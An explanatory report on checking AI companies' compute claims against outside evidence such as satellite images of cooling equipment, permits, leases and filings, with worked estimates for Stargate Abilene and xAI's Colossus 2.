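# Checking AI compute claims against outside evidence: public estimates, leases and commissioning records

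## What a compute claim says and what outsiders can observe

A compute claim is a statement about how much AI computing a company has, is running or has used, or about what the company uses it for. AI companies make such claims in press releases, securities filings and answers to regulators. They usually base the claims on their own monitoring data, which outsiders rarely see. Outsiders therefore have to check claims against other evidence, such as building permits, leases, power records and satellite images of cooling equipment.

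AI models run on specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Outside checking depends on buildings of that size being hard to hide, but outsiders have much more difficulty seeing what the chips inside are doing.

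Investors value companies partly on their computing capacity. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer, in case the United States ever caps that amount as a condition of selling chips to those companies.

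### Five kinds of claim

Announcements often combine figures for gigawatts, chips and operations, but each figure needs different evidence. It helps to sort claims into five kinds: capacity contracted, capacity installed, capacity running, compute used for a job, and the share of compute given to a purpose.

Contracted capacity is power or chips that someone has promised in a lease or service agreement, whether or not they exist yet. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), a results announcement from a company that rents out AI chips, reports approximately 3.7 GW of contracted power and 1.5 GW of active power. Treating the contracted figure as working capacity would overstate that capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Both figures are CoreWeave's own, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. Mytton's *AI data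 center energy in 2026* makes the same point about the whole industry, describing an announcement as a claim on power that has not yet been delivered.

Installed capacity is equipment physically in place. Energised capacity has a live power connection but may have no working chips. Running capacity is equipment that has power and works. Large sites open building by building, and Epoch AI says companies do not always make the stages clear. Even a finished site rarely draws its full capacity, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The 96 data centres in its database have 19.6 GW of capacity between them, so their average draw would be around 12 to 16 GW, though these figures are estimates rather than meter readings.

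The compute spent on a job, such as a training run, is the total number of arithmetic operations it used, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald distinguish this total from computational power, which is the number of operations a customer's chips can perform each second. A small cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a week, so calculating either figure from the other requires knowing how long the chips ran.

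The total in a compute claim depends partly on which computation is counted. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), developers counting compute for the AI Act must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They may leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, and the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. That declaration would be honest under the Commission's rules, but an inspector who measured the chips perfectly would still think the operator had greatly understated the total.

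Claims about purpose are the hardest to check. A company may state that a fifth of its chips serve safety research, or that it has paused training, which amounts to claiming that none are used for training. The site does not settle how its chips are used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location need not determine who uses it, since many customers rent computing remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how rival states could check each other, splits the task into confirming the uses a party declares and ruling out undeclared ones. One method for the second task, compute accounting, adds up all the declared and verified jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, no large hidden job fits. The method needs an accurate figure for total capacity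 and a verified account of every other job on the chips, so an error in either carries through to the conclusion about purpose.

### What the operator's own records contain

Internal telemetry is the operator's own record of chip counts, power draw, utilisation and job logs. According to Nvidia's documentation, its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service records each chip's model and serial number. It also takes repeated readings of power, energy used, clock speed, temperature and the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the circuits that do most AI arithmetic) are active. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the manual for a telemetry system that handles both Nvidia and AMD chips, lists a default interval of ten seconds between readings.

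With such data and logs showing which customer held which chips, an auditor could answer most questions about installed and running capacity, and many about jobs. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the cloud provider compiles allocation logs, billing records and any telemetry, calculates the operations for each customer, and checks the sum against the total chip-hours it billed. It reports the results twice a year. Where nobody has measured utilisation, the provider may use a default value, so even an inside audit can rest partly on a guess.

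The provider does nearly all of this work itself, which is a reason to look for another route. NVIDIA's software reports only on machines that the operator has enrolled, so analyzing data from those machines will not reveal a rack that lacks the software. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also separates existence (whether the stated assets are there) from completeness (whether the company has left anything out). A company that wants investors has a motive to overstate its capacity, so existence is the main thing to test. Completeness matters more for a company under a legal limit, which has a motive to understate its capacity. Completeness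 is also much harder to establish from outside, because missing even one site makes the count incomplete.

Out-of-band evidence reaches the checker by a route other than the operator's telemetry. It is more independent than telemetry but much coarser. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to checks such as security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The monitoring devices do not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust, so for now outsiders rely mostly on satellite images and open sources.

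### The outside sources

Six sources do most of the work, and each bears on some kinds of claim better than on others.

- Satellite companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell detailed images, and the Sentinel-2 satellite provides free but blurrier ones. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and substations, which bear on installed capacity. The method fails on some buildings: Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips.
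- Local authorities publish many of the permits for which developers apply. An air-quality permit normally lists the diesel backup generators and their size, which bears on planned capacity. Plans change, though, and at the largest AI sites the backup generators increasingly cover only part of the load.
- Landlords, tenants and listed companies produce leases and securities filings. These bear on contracted capacity, and the date on which a lease enters the accounts can also bear on when the tenant gained use of the site.
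- Contractors and test engineers write commissioning reports as they prove, stage by stage, that equipment works. Few become public. Those that do bear on the step from installed to running.
- Utilities and grid operators hold records of connections and consumption. They come closest to showing running capacity, except where a site generates its own power behind the meter.
- Chip makers report sales, from which Epoch AI estimates who owns which chips. This bears on a company's total installed capacity and seldom on a single site. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use.

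None of this outside evidence shows directly what a computing job was for. The evidence is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### From megawatts to operations

Outside evidence mostly concerns power, while many claims concern chips or operations. Three formulas connect them:

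Facility power ÷ peak PUE = IT power

IT power ÷ IT power per chip = number of chips

Number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation = operations

Facility power is all the electricity that a data centre can draw, including cooling and losses. IT power is the part that goes to servers, storage and networking. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility energy divided by IT energy, normally averaged over a year. The right ratio for estimating capacity is peak PUE, which compares facility and IT power at maximum power and tends to be slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. An analyst who divided peak facility power by an average like that would overestimate the number of chips at the site.

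The second formula requires the power used by each chip plus its share of the power used by the rest of the equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI calculates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that switches and other IT equipment raise this by another factor of 1.14. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power is 2.44 times GPU power, so the GPUs receive only about 41% of the facility's power. The formula also assumes that AI chips and their supporting equipment use all the IT power, which is false at any site with ordinary cloud servers or bitcoin machines.

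Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that lets chips calculate faster. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheets normally print twice that figure, which applies only to calculations "with sparsity", a technique that most work does not use. Chip names can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so a claim of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs, though in Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000.

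The European Commission also uses the third formula, written C = N × L × H × U, for developers who estimate their training compute from hardware. Here U is utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves. Telemetry systems use the word differently. The Omnia manual defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which the chip was executing at least one program. A chip can show 100% utilisation by that measure while running at a third of its peak speed, and a checker who put the 100% into the formula would overestimate the compute threefold.

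A hypothetical site with 140 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 100 MW of IT power. At 2.17 kW per chip, that supports about 46,000 chips, or about 116,000 H100-equivalents at 2.53 per chip. If all the chips are used for one training run for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) at an assumed 35% utilisation, they perform about 2 × 10^26 8-bit operations. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

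| Assumption in the example | Alternative | Change in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE of 1.4 | 1.2 | 17% more |
| Chips of 2.17 kW and 2.53 H100-equivalents | H100s, at about 1.27 kW each | 33% less |
| Utilisation of 35% | 20% | 43% less |
| Utilisation of 35% | 50% | 43% more |
| All chips on the job for 30 days | Half the chips, or 15 days | 50% less |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit, at half the peak speed | 50% less |

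The H100 row multiplies Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the chip by 1.82, the figure Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses to account for the rest of the server. A wrong guess about the chip distorts the estimate of computing capacity less than it distorts the chip count. The site would hold about 78,000 of the older chips instead of 46,000, but each would be much slower.

The last formula adds most of the uncertainty, and its errors are harder to reduce with outside evidence. An analyst can narrow down the PUE or the chip type with a better photograph or a purchase record, but outsiders can observe almost nothing about utilisation, the number format or how chips are divided between jobs. The European Commission asks developers, who have the telemetry, only for an estimate within 30%. It also counts every operation equally whatever its format, so an analyst cannot tell from the total alone which peak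 speed to use in the formula.

The chain is more useful for setting an upper limit. At full utilisation for the whole month, the hypothetical site could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. A company that claimed 2 × 10^27 would need to explain the discrepancy, even if the estimate of IT power were too low by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI expects four in five of its own estimates to fall within that margin. A claim of 10^26 would be well within the limit, but that would be very weak evidence for the claim, because the site could have been used for something else that month.

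Analysts who know the number and type of chips can also calculate the IT power from them and compare it with the estimate based on cooling equipment. Epoch AI trusts the chip-based figure more but can obtain it less often.

### When two sources count as two

Agreement between sources raises confidence only if they could have disagreed. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that CoreWeave had ended the quarter with 1.5 GW of active power. This matches CoreWeave's announcement but adds no evidence, because the article relays what the company said, and more articles like it would add none either. Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

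Dependence between estimates is harder to spot. Epoch AI infers the chips at many sites from its chip ownership dataset, but part of that dataset comes from its own study of data centres. Its figures for xAI's chips, for example, rest on its analysis of xAI's buildings. Using those figures to confirm the buildings' capacity would be circular, so Epoch relies only on the independent parts of the dataset. Estimates from two separate research groups can also be dependent if both take a peak PUE of 1.4 from the same source. If the site's true peak PUE is 1.2, their results will agree but both will be wrong.

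A Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a better case. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers in an image of one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch AI had no telemetry from Google to check this against, but a permit document gave a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The image and the permit were separate sources, and they would have disagreed if Google had built fewer towers than it planned. However, Epoch AI tuned its cooling model on reference cases, which may explain some of the match. Both figures also describe cooling, so they support a claim about installed capacity but don't show how many chips were running.

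Disagreement between sources can be more useful than agreement if the checker investigates it. The PCAOB standard requires an auditor who finds that two sources conflict to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict, so the auditor can't simply average them. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which look similar to cooling towers from above.

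## Stargate Abilene: several estimates of one building's power

Epoch AI faced a smaller disagreement over a campus in Abilene, Texas, where six sources gave different figures for each building's power. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. The data centre developer Crusoe planned the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The eight buildings have similar designs, so outsiders can check a figure for one building against company statements about the whole site.

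The six figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent, well below the midpoint of about 165 MW. Eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe gives for the campus, while eight at 190 MW would need 1,520 MW. This favours the lower figure, though the test is weak if one of the six figures was derived from Crusoe's 1.2 GW.

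### Where the figures come from

Epoch AI describes some of the six sources as direct reports of power capacity and others as results from its own models of cooling equipment and chips. Its database entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists three documents: Crusoe's impact report, an air permit application for the first two buildings, and a project profile by the construction company Mortenson that gives details of the substations.

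Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives 1.2 GW for the eight buildings, 206 MW coming online in 2025, and up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200s per building. It puts the gas power plant that Crusoe planned for the site at 350 MW, while Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a permit filing for 360 MW. The table converts this evidence into figures for one building, which may differ from the six values that Epoch AI compared.

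| Evidence | Who supplied it | Implied figure for one building |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW for eight buildings | Crusoe | 150 MW of facility power |
| 206 MW for the first two buildings | Crusoe | 103 MW of IT power, or 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
| Up to 50,000 GB200s per building | Crusoe | About 109 MW of IT power, or 152 MW of facility power at the same ratio |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | Epoch AI, partly from Mortenson | 150 MW of facility power, if the eight buildings need all of it |
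| Gas plant of 360 MW | Crusoe's permit filing | 180 MW if it serves two buildings, 45 MW if it serves eight |

Most of these rows depend on Crusoe, which wrote the impact report, filed for the permit and planned the load that the substations had to suit. A permit filing carries more legal weight than a sustainability report, but a change in Crusoe's design would alter both. The cooling equipment is the best candidate for an independent source, because Epoch AI counts it in photographs that Crusoe did not supply. The count still reflects Crusoe's design, since Crusoe chose how many cooling units to buy, but it can show that Crusoe has not installed everything it planned. In January 2026, Epoch AI found only about 80% of the cooling units in place at Building 4.

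The gas plant is a poor guide to the site's capacity. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says the turbines will eventually provide backup power in place of diesel generators. If backup power matched peak load, as analysts often assume, each building's peak load would be 45 MW, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation large enough for the first two buildings, yet its own figures put their combined facility power at 288 MW. An expansion in 2024 may have raised the substation's capacity, or the turbines may have covered the difference.

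Companies also leave it unclear whether they mean IT power or facility power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that reports of capacity at the Stargate sites have been inconsistent on this. Crusoe's report calls the 206 MW "data center capacity", which could mean either. Epoch AI has good reason to read it as IT power. If it were facility power, each building would have only about 74 MW for its IT equipment, and the whole campus would need 824 MW, far short of 1.2 GW. Oracle later told investors that six buildings represented 618 MW, which is again 103 MW each. Because the match is so exact, both companies probably took the number from the same design documents, so Oracle's statement helps settle what the number means but adds little evidence that it is correct. The statement is also a company disclosure, and no one has publicly compared it with Oracle's telemetry.

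The same ambiguity affected Epoch AI's count of working buildings. Oracle posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI took this to mean about 300 MW of facility power, or two buildings. If Oracle had meant facility power, 200 MW would have covered fewer than one and a half buildings.

Converting 103 MW of IT power into facility power requires a peak PUE. Crusoe designs its data centres for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, which would give 124 to 134 MW, below all six of Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's default of 1.4 gives 144 MW. Dividing Crusoe's 1.2 GW by the 824 MW of IT power that Oracle's statement implies for the campus gives 1.46, or 150 MW per building. A peak PUE above Crusoe's average is plausible, since cooling by outside air takes more electricity in a Texas summer. The choice of PUE alone changes the result by about 20%.

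Epoch AI's own pages differ slightly. Its dataset lists 288 MW of facility power for two buildings, or 144 MW each. Its satellite viewer for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), gives four buildings 421 MW of IT power, while the main entry gives 412 MW. The viewer's figure is about 105 MW per building, and 105 × 1.4 is 147, so the 147 MW may be based on an earlier estimate of IT power. The gap between 144 and 147 MW is about 2%, far smaller than the errors in the method.

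### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant limits how much power the computers can use. Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team uses cooling because power is the first thing it wants to know, and it often has little direct information about that. The estimate takes five steps.

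1. The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit. At Abilene, Epoch AI saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognised them as air-cooled chillers, which cool water and blow its heat into the outside air. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have fewer and larger fans.
2. The analyst counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. Large features are visible at a resolution of 50 cm per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally need better than 30 cm.
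3. A statistical model turns these features into a cooling capacity per unit. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with one model for air-cooled chillers and another for towers.
4. The analyst multiplies the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divides by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. The division is necessary because power supplies and lighting also give off heat inside the building.
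5. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

As a formula, the fourth step is:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

For scale, the seven cooling towers at Google's Omaha building have an estimated capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. Dividing the total by an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 191 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google gives 230 MW of facility power. As expected, the cooling capacity falls between the two.

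An error in the first step carries through to all the others. Crusoe has confirmed that step for Abilene by describing a closed water loop that rejects heat through air-cooled chillers. The company says such systems are unusual at this scale because they cost more to maintain, so an analyst who assumed a typical system could have chosen the wrong model.

### Counting chips instead

Where Epoch AI knows how many chips a building holds, it can skip the cooling equipment:

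IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Here the server power per chip covers everything inside the server, and the IT overhead is a factor of 1.14 for equipment outside it. Epoch AI based this factor on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and applies it to every type of chip.

For 50,000 GB200 GPUs at about 2.17 kW each, the formula gives 109 MW, within 6% of the 103 MW from Crusoe and Oracle. The comparison also helps to show whether Crusoe was counting single GPUs or pairs, since "GB200" can mean either. In an earlier announcement, carried by Business Wire in July 2024, Crusoe promised up to 100,000 GPUs per building, which would equal 50,000 pairs. At 2.17 kW each, 100,000 GPUs would need 217 MW of IT power, more than twice what the building has. The 50,000 must therefore refer to single GPUs, unless both power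 figures are badly wrong.

Crusoe supplied both the chip count and the 206 MW figure, so the agreement between them mostly confirms that Crusoe's design is consistent. Crusoe also gave the chip count as a maximum. It said that each building could operate "up to" 50,000 chips, which would be true even if the building were half empty.

A chip count can test a power estimate only if it was not calculated from that estimate. Epoch AI labels each count in its dataset as a company disclosure or an estimate, and it usually estimates counts by dividing a site's IT power by the power per chip. Converting such a count back into megawatts would return the original figure. For Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene, Epoch AI estimates 100,800 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Epoch AI reasons that these buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, which suggests the same number of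 servers, each using a little more power. The photographs helped with this estimate only because Epoch AI already had a chip count for the first two buildings.

### How large the errors have been

In two cases, Epoch AI obtained a cooling capacity that it regards as the true value, and its estimates nearly matched. One was the Omaha building, where the water flow in the permit converts to a capacity less than 1% above the estimate from the image. The conversion uses the industry convention that three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat.

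The convention assumes that each pass through the tower cools the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If Google ran the towers to cool the water by 15°F, the same flow would carry 50% more heat. The permit therefore confirms the nominal size of the equipment, but the heat it can remove depends on operating conditions such as the temperatures of the water and the outside air. Epoch AI says that, by manufacturers' specifications, the actual capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts, depending on those conditions, but it has not seen errors that large in practice.

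Epoch AI has also compared the model's predictions with less certain reference values, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. The predictions ranged from 77% to 118% of these values, most of which are themselves estimates with their own errors. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, after earlier versions had larger errors. The published range is therefore not a test on unseen buildings, and the model may do worse on a new site.

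More cautiously, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For its Abilene estimate of 103 MW, that means a range of 74 to 144 MW. If the same rate holds across the 96 sites in the database, about 19 estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI mistook condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site and got an implausibly high estimate of 1.5 GW. A mistake that inflated the estimate by 50% might have looked reasonable and gone into the database.

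Other buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centre, have no fans for the model to count, and Epoch AI leaves Amazon's design out of the cooling model altogether. Amazon reuses this design, and Epoch AI recognised a site in Mississippi because it resembled one in Indiana. At some other sites, part of the cooling system is out of view because water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Until then, analysts studying these buildings have to rely more on permits and company statements, the same sources that imagery is supposed to check.

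### How much a second estimate helps

Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 can be turned into a simple model of error. Suppose the errors are log-normal, which makes an estimate that is too high by some factor as likely as one that is too low by the same factor. In a normal distribution, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.26

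If an analyst averages the logarithms of n equally good estimates, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Multiplying this by 1.28 and taking the exponential gives the new 80% factor, which the table applies to a central estimate of 103 MW of IT power.

| Estimates combined | Correlation of errors | 80% factor | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
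| One | – | 1.40 | 74–144 MW |
| Two | 0 | 1.27 | 81–131 MW |
| Two | 0.5 | 1.34 | 77–138 MW |
| Six | 0 | 1.15 | 90–118 MW |
| Six | 0.5 | 1.29 | 80–133 MW |

Six estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are slightly less informative than two independent ones, and even an unlimited number with that correlation would only match two. The correlation at Abilene is unknown. It is presumably high between Crusoe's power figure and its chip count, and lower between either of those and a count of chillers. If two estimates of facility power both use a peak PUE of 1.4 and the true value is 1.25, both estimates and their average are 12% too high.

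The highest of six independent estimates with a σ of 0.26 would typically be about 1.9 times the lowest. In Epoch AI's range of 139 to 190 MW, the highest of the six figures is only 1.37 times the lowest. This narrower range could mean either that the sources at Abilene are more accurate than a typical estimate, which is likely for direct reports from the developer, or that they share some of their errors.

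Averaging is also a poor choice when one source is much better than the others. Suppose a direct report has a σ of 0.10 and an independent cooling estimate has a σ of 0.26. The best weighted average gives the report 87% of the weight, and the 80% factor improves only from 1.14 to 1.13. Epoch AI's choice to use the value it trusted most and check it against the others was therefore reasonable, though it relies heavily on Epoch AI's judgement about which source is best.

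Under the log-normal model, a mistake like the one at Fairwater should be rare. With a σ of 0.26, about one estimate in 120 should be off by more than a factor of two. That rate is too low if analysts sometimes misidentify the equipment, because such mistakes arise differently from ordinary measurement error. A second source of a different kind, such as a permit that names the cooling system, protects against these mistakes better than the table suggests.

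### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI computing, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, it is hard to tell from images how many chips a data centre has, what type they are, or how much power they consume. In its reply, the Federation concedes that satellites cannot see GPUs but argues that images can still verify visible infrastructure, follow construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The reply isn't wholly independent of Epoch AI's work, since its author contributed to Epoch AI's database and used that material in it.

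Heim and Pilz's point about power now looks too pessimistic for buildings with outdoor cooling equipment. If analysts identify that equipment correctly, they can estimate power capacity closely enough to reject a claim that is wrong by a factor of two. Anyone can buy images and repeat the count, at prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. But a photograph of the chillers does not show how much of its capacity a building uses. Epoch AI considers 60% to 80% typical, which would mean an average draw of 88 to 118 MW for a 147 MW building, but a given building could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

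Their doubts about chips are better founded. Epoch AI's chip number for Abilene started from information from Crusoe, and the images added only a hint that later buildings held a newer model. When the chips are unknown, power gives only a rough estimate of computing speed. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives that site 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Someone who knew the Omaha site's exact power but not which chips Google had installed would still be uncertain about its computing speed by a factor of more than two.

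The two sides are also partly discussing different buildings. The Federation limits its argument mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, where the equipment is easy to see. Heim and Pilz were concerned with the spread of computing power in general, including in smaller data centres, some of them in ordinary urban buildings. Good estimates for Abilene don't answer their objection for these smaller sites.

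### Comparing Epoch AI with SemiAnalysis

The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, along with permits, property records and power data, to track about 5,000 data centres. It sells the full model to clients, so the public can compare only some of its results with Epoch AI's. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared a public SemiAnalysis ranking with Epoch AI's figures at the start of the year. The two disagreed most clearly about Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI expected to be the first to reach 1 GW but SemiAnalysis ranked fourth.

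Part of the difference comes from what each group counts. SemiAnalysis treats several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast networks link them for training, and its top two entries were groups of Google sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI generally counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one data centre. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus sites at more than 1 GW, with about 500 MW of that for AI. Epoch AI's figures cover only AI computing, so comparing one with the larger number would show a twofold difference that comes entirely from the definitions.

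These figures may also measure different kinds of power. Data Center Richness describes Epoch AI's threshold as 1 GW of IT power, but when Epoch AI announced its database, it forecast that New Carlisle would reach 1 GW of total facility power in January 2026, or about 830 MW of IT power at its default ratio for Amazon. If SemiAnalysis ranked sites by AI power, New Carlisle's fourth place would mean it had no more than about 500 MW, and the two groups' estimates would differ by a factor of at least 1.7. If SemiAnalysis ranked sites by total capacity, the estimates might not conflict.

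Even close agreement between the two would be only partly independent confirmation, because Epoch AI based its default peak PUE of 1.4 partly on a public SemiAnalysis post. That post used 1.35 for a typical rented data centre full of Nvidia chips. At a PUE of 1.35, Abilene's 103 MW of IT power becomes 139 MW of facility power, the same as the lowest of Epoch AI's six figures, although that may be a coincidence.

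## Colossus 2: a gigawatt claim tested by cooling equipment and a prospectus

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok AI models. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was a working gigawatt cluster, but Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February. In June, figures in SpaceX's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares, put the clusters already online at less than half a gigawatt. Nobody has publicly compared any of these numbers with xAI's telemetry, so the only checks on Musk's claim are outside estimates and a later legal filing.

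### What Musk claimed

On 17 January, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was "now operational", called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and added, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Epoch AI replied on 19 January that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Epoch said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) at full power, even in winter. Both original posts appear in *Илон Маск снова преувеличил*, an article on the technology news site ITC.ua.

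Musk's wording best fits power that was already running, rather than installed or planned. He called the cluster operational, and an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April makes most sense if 1 GW was already there. Journalists read the post the same way. Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) reported that the site was operating at 1 GW, more than San Francisco uses at peak. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported 1 GW running on about 550,000 chips and cited an Epoch AI chart to show how quickly xAI was building.

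SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses "gigawatt-scale" for facilities with the design capacity to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. An unfinished site can meet that definition, so this weaker claim about Colossus 2 could have been true, but Musk did not limit the claim in his post to design capacity.

Musk also didn't say whether he meant IT power or facility power. The 550,000 GPUs reported in the press would need about 1,190 MW of IT power, at about 2.17 kW each, while 1 GW of facility power would support only about 330,000 of them at a peak PUE of 1.4. This suggests that he meant IT power. But his post gave no chip count, so he may have meant facility power, which would make the claim easier to meet.

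### The cooling test

The figure of 350 MW of cooling appears in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 3DTested's copy of an article from the news site Tom's Hardware. That would support about 160,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, less than a third of 550,000.

The log-normal model of error used for Abilene gives a rough idea of how unlikely such a large mistake would be. With a σ of 0.26, the gap between claim and estimate is:

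ln(1,000 ÷ 350) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 4.0 standard deviations

If the site could cool 1,000 MW of IT equipment, the model implies that Epoch AI would estimate 350 MW or less about once in 30,000 attempts. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the 80% range behind the model is almost no guide to how often Epoch AI makes very large errors. A log-normal distribution assumes that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which allows for more very large errors, gives odds of about one in 140 when fitted to the same 80% range.

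The result also depends on whether Musk meant facility power or IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of facility power includes 714 MW of IT power. The table gives the chance of an estimate as low as 350 MW if the claim were true, not the chance that the claim was true.

| Meaning of "1 GW" | IT power to cool | Distance from 350 MW | Chance, log-normal | Chance, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
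| IT power | 1,000 MW | 4.0 standard deviations | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Facility power | 714 MW | 2.7 standard deviations | 1 in 300 | 1 in 50 |

Even the factor-of-two error that manufacturers' specifications allow would raise the cooling estimate to only 700 MW. That is far short of 1,000 MW but very close to 714 MW, so the estimate is strong evidence against a gigawatt of IT power and weaker evidence against a gigawatt of facility power.

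Misidentified equipment wouldn't necessarily support Musk's claim. xAI was installing air-cooled condensers, the type of unit that Epoch AI mistook for cooling towers at Fairwater. If Epoch AI repeated that mistake at Colossus 2, the true capacity was below 350 MW. For Musk's claim to be true, Epoch AI would have to have missed equipment with at least as much capacity as everything it counted. It could have missed temporary coolers, which its database entry for the site, *Colossus 2*, allows for in a forecast for 2027, but they would have had to provide more than 360 MW in January.

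### Cooling comes before chips

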